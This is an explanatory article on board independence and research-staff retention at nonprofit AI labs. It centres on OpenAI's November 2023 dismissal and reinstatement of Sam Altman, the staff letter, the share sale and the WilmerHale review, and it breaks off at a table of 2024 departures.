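# Board Independence and the Continuity of Research Staff in Nonprofit AI Labs

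## Who governs a nonprofit lab, and the two positions

A nonprofit AI lab is a research organisation with no owners entitled to its profits, or a company that such an organisation controls. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, and a nonprofit still controls it. The Allen Institute for AI, in Seattle, and the Alan Turing Institute, in London, are themselves charities. Between 2023 and 2026, each lab had a dispute over its leadership or direction, lost researchers, or both.

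The directors of a nonprofit lab have a legal duty to keep it to its mission, so they need enough independence to judge and, if necessary, dismiss the chief executive. The lab also needs to keep the researchers who do its work, many of whom could earn more elsewhere. These needs usually do not conflict, but they did at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Whether a board should hold to a decision that may drive away the lab's staff depends partly on directors' legal duties and partly on empirical facts about researchers.

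### What directors owe, and to whom

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out or sue them. A nonprofit has no shareholders. In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann described its defining rule as the non-distribution constraint, which allows the organisation to make a surplus but not to hand it to the people who control it. Eldar and Ørberg, in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), treat the rule as a commitment device, because managers who cannot take the surplus have less reason to stray from the charitable purpose. Hwang and Lund, in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), raise a problem the rule leaves unsolved, which is who will watch the managers when there are no shareholders to do it.

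A nonprofit lab's board has legal responsibility for governing it. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, in the edition issued by Attorney General Xavier Becerra, lists the directors' duties as overseeing senior management, making policy, and ensuring that the organisation carries out its mission faithfully. (Californian lawyers call the usual charitable form a "public benefit corporation". Elsewhere in this debate, the term means a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects.) The board usually appoints the officers, must review the chief executive's pay, and can dismiss the chief executive. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the lawyers Michael Peregrine and Robert Louthian and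 the governance scholar Charles Elson, describes the chief executive as the board's delegate, whose performance the directors must monitor however valuable he or she is.

A board may delegate only some of its authority. The law firm Adler & Colvin, in *What Every Nonprofit Board Member Should Know*, cites a California court that struck down a board's decision to give a manager complete control of the corporation's property in return for periodic reports. The court held that a board may grant authority to act but "cannot delegate its function to govern". The ruling concerned a manager, not a workforce, but the principle seems to rule out a standing promise to do whatever the staff decide.

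Directors owe a duty of care, which means acting as an ordinarily prudent person would in their position: attending meetings, asking questions, and reading the accounts. The California Department of Justice adds that they should use their own judgment and not simply adopt the recommendations of management or staff. Directors also owe a duty of loyalty, which means putting the organisation's interests ahead of their own. A director who breaches either duty may have to pay for the damage personally. Many lawyers add a duty of obedience, or fidelity to the mission, though some scholars dispute that it is a separate obligation. The distinction makes little difference for a charity. As the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains, a nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes.

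In England and Wales, a charity's trustees are the people who govern it, whatever their title. The Charity Commission's *The essential trustee* requires them to do what they "(and no one else)" decide will best carry out the charity's purposes. They must also think about the long term as well as the short term, and avoid exposing the charity's assets, beneficiaries or reputation to undue risk. A trustee facing a staff walkout could cite this guidance to justify either standing firm or giving way.

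Some charities have voting members who elect the directors, and some let an outside body name one or more of them. In many, the sitting directors elect their own successors, which makes the board self-perpetuating. Such a board is central to what Hwang and Lund call nonprofit enterprise, because it keeps investors from controlling the business. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), insulation from shareholders can keep managers steady and attentive to purpose but can also lead to inefficient operations. The California Department of Justice warns that directors sometimes become entrenched in their positions and suggests that boards consider limiting terms.

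### Who can call a board to account

Typically, only the directors and the state attorney general have standing to sue the board of an American nonprofit. Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, does not give donors standing, and employees typically lack it too. A researcher who thinks the directors have betrayed the mission can complain to the attorney general, go to the press, or resign.

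Attorneys general rarely act, but an earlier draft of *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* recounts a case in which one did. In 2002 Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the stake held by the trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate maker. Pennsylvania's attorney general argued in court that a sale could devastate a town where about 6,200 people worked for the company. A judge issued a temporary injunction, the trust dropped the plan, and an overhaul of its board followed. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff argued in a 2008 article, cited by Hwang and Lund, that the intervention reduced both shareholder value and social welfare. If they are right, an attorney general who steps in may be serving local voters more than the charity's purpose.

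The opposite worry is that a regulator will do too little. Eldar and Ørberg cite research suggesting that a state attorney general lacks a full incentive to police a large nonprofit whose activities reach beyond the state. That description fits a lab whose stated beneficiary is humanity fairly well. They would prefer a regulator like the Charity Commission, which investigates charities and publishes its findings. In its inquiry into the Cowesby Trust, the Commission found that none of the charity's spending had furthered its stated purpose, and a former trustee was disqualified for ten years. The Commission can also appoint or remove trustees when a charity's own trustees or members cannot.

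Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, think some government authority must stay alert, because a for-profit subsidiary may put its profits above the charity's purpose. Regulators have the strongest case for acting when money has been misdirected. Whether a board was right to lose confidence in a chief executive is a question of judgment, and a regulator is unlikely to answer it in the few days that a staff revolt may last, so in practice the directors have to act without a regulator's help.

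### Independence from whom

An independent director is ordinarily a board member who is not an employee and has no financial or personal ties likely to bias their judgment. In disputes at AI labs, "independent" can mean independent of management, of investors and funders, or of staff. People who praise or criticise a board's independence often do not specify which meaning they intend.

Independence from management is the oldest of these concerns. The California Department of Justice suggests that it may be wise to keep paid officers off the board, because they depend on the organisation for their livelihoods and the board has to oversee them. California law also limits how many directors may be paid for work other than serving on the board. Even with these safeguards, outside directors meet a few times a year and get much of their information from the chief executive they are supposed to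 judge.

Eldar and Ørberg care most about independence from investors. They argue that American law focuses on the wrong people. It heavily regulates nonprofits with one dominant donor, although a donor with no financial stake in the business has good reason to want the mission served, while an investor in a nonprofit's for-profit arm has reason to want something else. They found no jurisdiction that explicitly requires a nonprofit's board to be independent of such investors, and they concede that such a rule might not be enough. OpenAI's board was formally independent of Microsoft, yet Microsoft supplied capital, could set up a competing business, and could hire OpenAI's employees. This kind of influence, held by whoever can withhold the money, is called funder control, and it doesn't require a board seat. It also makes an exit threat (a credible statement by staff that they will leave unless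 the board changes a decision) far more serious, because staff with another job waiting can more easily leave.

Independence from the staff gets less attention. A board can have it even if employees help choose the directors. The Charity Commission notes that a charity's rules may let particular groups appoint trustees, but those trustees must act solely in the charity's interests, not on behalf of whoever appointed them. A trustee elected by the researchers would therefore have no duty to represent them. The Commission also thinks involving staff in planning can be helpful, and distance from them has drawbacks. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* speculates that OpenAI's directors misjudged the reaction to Altman's dismissal because they were so far removed from employees' daily experience.

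A board can be independent of investors but not of the chief executive, for example when the chief executive has picked the directors from among old friends. Such directors may be unable to judge the chief executive impartially.

### What is lost when researchers leave

Staff continuity means keeping the researchers and teams that a lab's programme depends on. It matters partly because they know things that aren't written down, such as which unpublished experiments failed, how to rescue a large training run that is failing, and who should check whose code. Much of this knowledge belongs to a team more than to any one member, so a lab that keeps half the team may keep much less than half the knowledge.

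Departures can also make recruiting harder. Researchers want to work alongside people they admire, so losing a few well-known colleagues can put off candidates who have never met anyone on the board. The harm to recruiting doesn't necessarily depend on how much know-how the lab loses. The departure of a celebrated scientist who no longer runs experiments may make the lab much less attractive to candidates but take away little practical knowledge, while the reverse may be true of an engineer unknown outside the lab.

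Personal commitment to the mission may be the hardest thing to replace when staff leave. Hwang and Lund argue that when people believe an organisation's purpose is authentic, it motivates employees throughout the organisation and leads them and other stakeholders to enforce it. If so, a lab could replace its most committed people with others who are equally skilled and have nobody left who would object when it drifted from its mission. Commitment can outlast employment, though. Former OpenAI employees were among the signatories of *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect the nonprofit's control of the company, but they could no longer object from inside.

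### The argument for continuity

Put as an argument, the case for keeping the researchers runs as follows.

1. In practice the mission consists of work by particular people, whom the lab cannot quickly replace. (Factual.)
2. Those people can leave at short notice, and together. (Factual.)
3. Rivals with weaker commitments to the mission will hire them. (Factual.)
4. Directors owe their duty to the mission, and not to any single decision they have made. (Legal.)

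It follows that a board which scatters its researchers in order to enforce a decision has defeated its own purpose.

Scholars have mostly supplied the premises without drawing the conclusion. Yaron Nili, a corporate-law professor then at the University of Wisconsin, came close in November 2023, when he said that software firms rely so heavily on specialised employees that protecting the workforce is critical for a board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that employees have more leverage than ordinary shareholders, who wait for a company to grow, because employees can cripple it by leaving and skilled AI developers who quit soon find other work. In the chapter's account, OpenAI's directors had little choice but to give way or risk destroying the enterprise, including its social mission. It treats this as a defect in the structure, not as a reason to admire the outcome.

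The factual premises can be tested. If researchers are hard to replace, a lab's output should fall after a team leaves and stay down for some time, compared with similar labs that lost nobody. Whether researchers really leave has to be measured by counting departures rather than signatures on a letter, because signing is much easier than resigning. Where they go is usually public, but whether their new employers have "weaker commitments" is harder to establish. That requires an agreed standard, such as a published safety policy or a board with the power to stop a release.

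Even if its factual premises are all true, the argument for continuity has a weakness: it treats the mission and the organisation as nearly the same thing. In California, a charity that dissolves must pass its assets to another nonprofit with similar purposes, so a charitable purpose can outlast the organisation that served it. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson leave open whether destroying a company could be consistent with its nonprofit board's mission. A defender of continuity can fairly reply that a board cannot transfer researchers as it can assets, because researchers choose where they work.

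Keeping a research team intact serves the mission only while the team is working on that mission. If the chief executive has turned the lab towards something else, keeping the team together under the same leader takes the lab further off course, and faster. The case for continuity is therefore much stronger when the directors object to a leader's manner or competence than when they object to the lab's direction.

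### The argument for independence

Those who want the board to stand firm rely on different premises.

1. Staff may back a leader for reasons that have little to do with the mission: personal loyalty, the value of their shares, or ignorance of what the directors know. (Factual.)
2. Somebody who does not answer to the leader has to judge the leader, and in a nonprofit only the board has the legal power to act on that judgment. (Legal, though whether outside directors judge well is a factual matter.)
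3. A board that reverses itself whenever staff threaten to leave cannot remove any leader whom the staff support. (True by definition, though whether one retreat invites further threats is factual.)

So a board that has reached its decision with care should keep to it, even at the price of departures.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives the fullest account of why staff might favour the wrong leader. It coins the word "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in a company's future profits. Employees on a plain salary want a stable employer and have little to gain from a gamble, but those with shares gain enormously if it succeeds, so they will tend to prefer a leader who takes it. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024, for example, valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

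A charity has no shares to give, so at the Allen Institute or the Turing Institute the premise has to rest on loyalty or poor information rather than on financial interest. The premise is also hard to test where employees do hold shares, because an employee who sincerely believes in the leader and one who is protecting a fortune will sign the same letter. It would help to compare employees with large and small holdings, and to study how staff behave at labs that pay only salaries.

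Hwang and Lund's work supports the opposite view. If shared purpose makes employees enforcers of the mission, their support for a leader is evidence in the leader's favour. The California Department of Justice's advice to boards already treats staff opinion as some evidence, listing staff dissatisfaction among the signs that a chief executive may not deserve a raise. It would be odd to count discontent against a leader but give support no weight. But staff cannot judge how the leader deals with the board, because only the directors would know if a chief executive was frank with researchers but evasive with directors.

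Peregrine, Louthian and Elson, the clearest advocates of the independence position, argue in their CLS Blue Sky Blog article that directors should have the courage to reverse decisions based on mistaken impressions or inaccurate data. But they also argue that a board that reverses mainly because of outside pressure will almost always lose its credibility. A threat by staff to leave is both information and pressure. It may reveal something about the leader that the directors had missed, and it increases the harm that would follow from acting on what they already knew. One way to separate the two is for directors to ask whether they would have decided differently had they known the staff's opinion beforehand, with nobody threatening to leave. If so, changing course is a correction; otherwise they would be doing it to avoid the damage of losing staff, which may still be a good reason.

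The same three writers suggest that a successful staff revolt could embolden employees elsewhere to defy unpopular decisions, and they compare it to unionisation without a union. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in November 2023 that an abrupt change of leader nearly always brings turmoil, but that boards should still make such changes when they think them necessary.

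A board that yields to the staff can still dismiss a chief executive whom they dislike or do not much care about, so the claim that it has no power of removal left is too strong. But it can no longer remove a popular chief executive, and a lab most needs an independent board when a popular leader misleads the directors.

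## OpenAI, November 2023: the board dismisses its chief executive

Four of OpenAI's six directors concluded that their chief executive, Sam Altman, was not being honest with them, and they dismissed him on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Wednesday the board had agreed to take him back. Several of the people involved have since testified about that week in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought over the company's turn towards profit (KTVU's *Live updates* reported that a jury decided he had sued too late). The testimony clarifies much of what the directors were thinking but less about the staff, because hundreds of people threatened to leave and only a few of them have explained why in court.

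### Six directors and the fourth vote

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit to raise capital. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it with capped returns, while the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. The independent directors held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's departure.

Three of the six directors ran the company: Altman, Greg Brockman, who was its president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three worked elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Dismissing Altman required four votes, so the three outsiders needed the vote of someone who worked for him, and Sutskever voted with them.

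OpenAI's statement described a majority of the board as independent. That was true of the four directors who remained after the vote, but not of the six who held office before it. Three of those six were company executives, including the chief executive whom the board had to judge.

Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He objected to the word "planning", because for most of that time the idea was not feasible. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Then several directors left in quick succession; he remembered only that their reasons differed. Their departures created the opportunity. The board chose its own members, so if the remaining six, including Altman, had filled the empty seats before removing him, the opportunity might have been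 lost.

Sutskever voted with Toner in November 2023, though he had at one point supported her leaving the board. In October she had published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and talked to Altman about whether she should leave. OpenAI's lawyer also asked him about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, which he knew of only vaguely. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The lawyer was presumably suggesting that a director with no shares in OpenAI can still favour a competitor, and a ban on holding equity would not prevent that.

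### The directors' case against Altman

The three outside directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to back up what he had told them. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He sent a 52-page document only to the three directors, as a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He left Altman out because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He believed the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman.

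The outside directors gave their own reasons for the dismissal at the 2026 trial. Toner testified that there was "no single cause" but a "pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). As an example, she said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal). She also said Altman had a habit of "putting words in other people's mouths" to steer them where he wanted (The Ringer, 2026). McCauley said in a recorded deposition that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and that senior staff were raising their own concerns (Piedmont Exedra).

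McCauley's most specific accusation was that Altman had wrongly claimed legal clearance to launch GPT-4 Turbo in India without a review by OpenAI's internal safety board, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. Altman denied trying to deceive the board when he testified on 12 May, in a session covered by Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

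The four senior people who gave similar accounts were not independent of one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's document came from Murati, as did his account of the GPT-4 Turbo episode. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the colleague whose legal opinion was in question, and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He also repeated claims about how Altman and Brockman had left earlier employers, which he had heard only from Murati. He named several colleagues the directors might want to talk to, but could not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not approached them himself, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." McCauley had received Sutskever's document before she voted.

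Still, the outside directors knew firsthand, without relying on Murati, that nobody had briefed them about ChatGPT. Altman's defenders can reply that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a modest research preview and that few people there expected much of it. That is a fair answer to one omission but a weaker answer to repeated ones, and Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things". Sutskever now regrets relying on second-hand knowledge, but he told the lawyer questioning him that he had not since learned any facts that changed his view.

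### From the announcement to the settlement

The board said in its statement on Friday 17 November that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. The directors named Murati interim chief executive and said they anticipated "a seamless transition". Brockman was to lose the chair but stay on as president. He had known nothing of the plan, according to Fortune (2024), and he resigned that evening. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left the same day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Brockman and Pachocki had both left within hours of the statement, before anyone had circulated a letter.

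Over the weekend the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them, as McCauley recalled it, "There's been an evil coup." Murati moved to rehire Altman, and on Sunday he came to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate his return. The board refused and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became the second interim chief executive in three days. Shear promised to investigate the process that led to Altman's removal, which he said had "seriously damaged our trust", according to PYMNTS.

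Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported that on Sunday Microsoft committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the next day that he would back Altman whether he worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft. This was a very direct form of funder control, because Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's whole workforce without needing anything from the directors.

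Marc Benioff of Salesforce offered to match the pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and an investor told reporters that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. Customers who wanted a second supplier began calling Anthropic and Cohere, another developer. Thrive Capital led a group of investors trying to arrange Altman's return, and some venture funds considered legal action. The funds didn't specify what kind, and it is hard to see what claim they could have brought against the nonprofit's board, since they were not members of the nonprofit.

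On Monday 20 November most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter telling the board that they might resign and join the Microsoft subsidiary, and would do so "imminently" unless the board met their conditions. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the main ones: the resignation of every current director, the appointment of two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and the reinstatement of Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, who had publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal, also signed, in effect demanding his own resignation from the board.

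After Sutskever changed sides, the three outsiders still controlled the board with three of its four votes. They remained resolute on Monday night and were ready to test whether employees would really quit, according to a person whom The Irish Times described as having direct knowledge of the talks. They settled on Tuesday 21 November. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. The new board promised to commission a review of what had happened. Fortune (2023) reported Altman's formal reinstatement on 29 November.

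The signatories had therefore won most of what they asked for, though one of the directors who had dismissed Altman kept his seat, and Altman stayed off the board until March 2024. The directors still had their legal powers, and no court, regulator or vote forced them to give way. They did so because they expected that the organisation would otherwise have no staff left.

### How many people signed

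Reports of the number of signatures vary widely, mostly because people kept signing all day. The journalist Kara Swisher gave an early figure of 505 out of 700 employees, which Tech Monitor repeated. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 out of roughly 770. Silicon Republic counted 599 names on a published copy, and Fortune (2023) reported more than 700 of 770. The Irish Times reported that the total had reached 747 of 770 by the end of Monday.

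The disagreement is partly about the size of the staff. The 505 signatures represent 72% of the staff if OpenAI had 700 employees, and 66% if it had 770. Later reports repeat the figure of 770, which is probably more accurate. On that basis, about two thirds of the staff signed the letter in its first hours and 97% had signed by night, leaving 23 who had not.

The first 500 signatures are probably better evidence of conviction than the last 200. The first few hundred people signed without knowing how many colleagues would follow. Those who waited until the afternoon knew that most of the company had signed, including Murati and other senior managers, and that a missing name might be noticed if Altman came back. Staff were also publicly posting the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman was answering many of them with heart emojis (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

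The campaign extended beyond rank-and-file staff. According to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the signatories said the leadership team had already urged the directors to resign in favour of a new board. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that, as she understood it, one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the petition. She didn't say how she knew, and the claim needs a second source. If it is right, some of what looked like staff opinion was also investor opinion.

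### Why people signed

The signatories complained that, despite many requests, the directors had never supplied written evidence that Altman had not been candid, and that the process had "undermined our mission and company". They did not argue that he had been candid. They also asked for new independent directors, so on its face the letter objects to the four particular directors rather than to independent oversight as such.

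Sutskever testified that he backtracked and signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati has also said that she supported Altman's return because she feared OpenAI would fall apart. The two executives had supplied nearly all the written evidence against him. Sutskever, one of the best-informed signatories, still believed what he had written, so his signature cannot have meant that he now thought Altman was honest. Nobody knows how many of the other 745 signatories had similar reservations, so the board could not safely read the total as a measure of confidence in Altman.

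Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, told the jury that she signed the demand for the directors' departure only because she feared that without Altman, OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less devoted to AI safety. She believed his return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate", Business Insider reported from the trial. She also testified that she had been uneasy about the new directors, who in her view lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced.

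If many people reasoned as Campbell did, Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat to leave believable, because everyone had somewhere to go, and also gave the staff most worried about safety a reason to want Altman back at OpenAI. Otherwise he would be running a laboratory inside Microsoft with much the same people and no nonprofit board above it. She and the others saw a choice between OpenAI with Altman and no OpenAI. If the directors had been able to offer a stable OpenAI under another chief executive, some of these staff might have accepted it.

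The signatures largely reflected what employees expected one another to do, as withdrawals do in a bank run. Depositors who think their bank is sound will still withdraw their money if they expect others to do so. Similarly, a researcher who would happily have worked for Shear had little reason to stay once she believed her team was leaving, and every new signature strengthened that belief.

The three witnesses are not a representative sample. Lawyers selected them, Musk's side called Campbell, and they testified two to three years after the event, when all three had left OpenAI. People who have fallen out with an employer may remember their loyalty as more reluctant than it was. Some employees surely signed because they admired Altman and thought the directors had treated him badly, but nobody had a reason to call them as witnesses on this point.

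### The share sale

OpenAI's employees also had money at stake that week. They were in the middle of a tender offer, in which outside investors buy shares from staff. According to Shontell, Thrive Capital and possibly others had offered to buy at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the offer was due to end at the beginning of December. Nobody had yet wired the money, and Shontell judged the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. Thrive was also leading the investors' efforts to bring him back, so the employees hoping to sell and their prospective buyer wanted the same outcome. The employees' sale went through in February 2024, after Altman had returned.

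The pending share sale makes it hard to tell from the letter whether support for Altman reflected a sincere judgment about him and the mission. Employees who admired him would have signed, but so would employees who had no view of him and were two weeks from selling shares worth at least the price of a house. The two groups also overlap, because the people who had been at OpenAI longest were likely to hold the most shares and have the closest ties to him. Even a complete list of shareholdings would not separate the motives very well, since only 23 people did not sign, which leaves little variation to explain. The time at which each person signed might be more informative, if large holders turned out to have signed first.

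Employees had a financial reason to threaten to leave, but it's less clear that they had one to follow through. Their shares would be worth very little if everyone left, so the best result for shareholders was to sign, have their demands met and stay. But if the sale was already off without Altman, they had much less financial reason to stay under Shear, and Microsoft and Salesforce were both hiring. The board had been prepared to test whether employees would leave, but it didn't. Apart from Brockman and the three people who left on the Friday, nobody did.

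Sutskever's case shows how hard it is to infer motives from shareholdings. He testified in his deposition that he was not concerned about losing his equity that weekend, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what it had been worth. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that at the trial he put his stake at about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025. He also thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. With that much invested in the company, he has nothing obvious to gain from standing by the claim that its chief executive was a habitual liar, which makes him a more credible witness on that point. His explanation for signing the letter deserves more caution, because a wish to save OpenAI and a wish to save his shares would both have led him to sign.

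### Whether destroying OpenAI could serve its mission

In the letter's most quoted passage, as Neowin printed it, the employees accused the board of telling senior managers that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever described the exchange in his deposition. At a meeting after the dismissal, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner, one of the directors, answered to the effect that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

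In general, Toner had a good case. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and the company's survival isn't part of it. Its 2018 Charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shares its values and concern for safety and comes close to building such a system first. A director who could never accept the end of the company would be treating the company, rather than the mission, as the purpose. Toner held no equity, so she could consider that outcome without a financial stake in it, as the 2019 structure intended. Executives who had spent years building the company probably saw her detachment as indifference.

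The executives had the stronger argument about that week. Microsoft had promised jobs to the whole staff, so if OpenAI had collapsed, the same researchers would have gone on building similar systems, and the directors would have had no authority over them. Defending the collapse on mission grounds requires believing that the disruption would have slowed the work usefully, or that Microsoft would have handled it more responsibly than an OpenAI under Altman. Campbell, for one, believed Microsoft would handle it less responsibly. Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, but that at that point the answer was "definitely" no.

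The directors also briefly considered a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over OpenAI. Toner told her colleagues about the proposal on the Saturday or the Sunday. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leadership, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who expressed excitement and raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended almost immediately.

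Such a merger would have given some support to the view that the mission could survive the company, since the work would have passed to a lab whose founders had left OpenAI and said they cared more about safety. But employees who had just been told of "an evil coup" seem unlikely to have followed the directors to a competitor, and Microsoft had offered them jobs that would let them keep working for Altman.

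### What the WilmerHale review found

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee the promised review, and in December they chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it (OpenAI, 2023). The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the former board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but has not released the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024).

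WilmerHale found that the former directors had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, and that their statement of 17 November accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers or business partners.

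The review found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without telling important stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had expected his dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith.

WilmerHale added that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", meaning that the board was not obliged to dismiss him. Readers have sometimes taken those words as an acquittal, but they leave open whether the directors were right, since a board may dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to.

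The review also calls for some caution because Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and the staff letter had named Taylor as the kind of director its signatories wanted. A finding that Altman had to leave would have undermined the agreement that put them in charge. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence, though he felt too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Without the full report, outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed what the former directors told them.

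WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the cause of the dismissal seems to conflict with McCauley's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo. The conflict mostly disappears if the directors' complaint was that Altman had misinformed people about a safety review, not that the model was dangerous. This matters for the argument about continuity, whose strength depends on whether directors object to a leader's manner or to the lab's direction. A lack of candour does not fit either category well, because directors who cannot believe the chief executive cannot reliably tell which direction the lab is taking.

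### Whether the board was right, and whether it was ready

The evidence on the merits of the board's decision is very different from the evidence on how the directors carried it out. Some critics conflate the two when they use the events of that week to argue that independent directors backfire.

The testimony makes it likely that the directors had real grounds for distrusting Altman. Two of his closest colleagues described the same behaviour, and the outside directors had seen some of it themselves. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board can't accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and misleads others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. But Musk's lawyers had hired him at $1,500 an hour and asked him to assume their version of the facts was true. The directors never tested the allegations by interviewing the other people Sutskever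 had named or by putting them to Altman, so although they may have been right about him, their evidence was too weak to establish it.

Even if the directors' distrust of Altman was well founded, whether dismissing him was best for the mission depended on who would run OpenAI next and who would still work there. They had prepared very little for either. They announced "the utmost confidence" in Murati, who within three days had tried to rehire Altman, lost the post and signed a letter against them. They expected Brockman to remain as president after removing him from the board without warning. They seem to have had no plan for how Microsoft would react, though OpenAI depended on its money and computing power.

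Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He had dealt with Toner and McCauley only infrequently that year, and recalled that neither came to every board meeting in person. That distance may help explain why the directors misjudged the staff, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Sutskever worked among the staff as chief scientist and had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

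One defence of the board's haste is that Altman would almost certainly have heard about a full inquiry with dozens of interviews. The majority depended on the vote of Sutskever, who was an employee. With advance warning, Altman could have pressed Sutskever to change his vote, rallied the staff or brought in investors, and events after the announcement suggest that he would have succeeded. Directors who distrust a popular chief executive may therefore have to choose between preparing properly and being able to act at all.

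Even after dismissing Altman, the directors gave no specifics when the leadership team asked for them. Secrecy before the vote does not explain this, because they could now have told the staff something about the GPT-4 Turbo episode or the launch of ChatGPT. Perhaps they were protecting Murati, who had supplied most of their screenshots and whom they had just put in charge. Their silence left employees to choose between supporting a leader they knew and believing an accusation that nobody would substantiate.

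Better preparation might have changed the number of signatures more than the result. Written evidence would have answered the letter's main complaint. Waiting a few weeks for the tender offer to close would have removed the staff's most immediate financial motive, although they would still have held any unsold shares. An interim chief executive who had agreed in advance to see the decision through would have given researchers a reason to believe that their colleagues would stay. But Microsoft could still have offered them all jobs, and if even a few team leaders had accepted, everyone else would have reconsidered staying.

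## OpenAI, 2024 to 2025: departures and the attorneys general's conditions

Altman's return in November 2023 ended the threat of a mass walkout, but over the next year OpenAI lost its chief scientist, its chief technology officer, its chief research officer and several leaders of its long-term safety work. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure, on conditions that included rules about the independence of its directors.

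### Who left in 2024

The table lists some of the best-known departures, with the reasons each person gave in public.

| Who left | Role | Date in 2024 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
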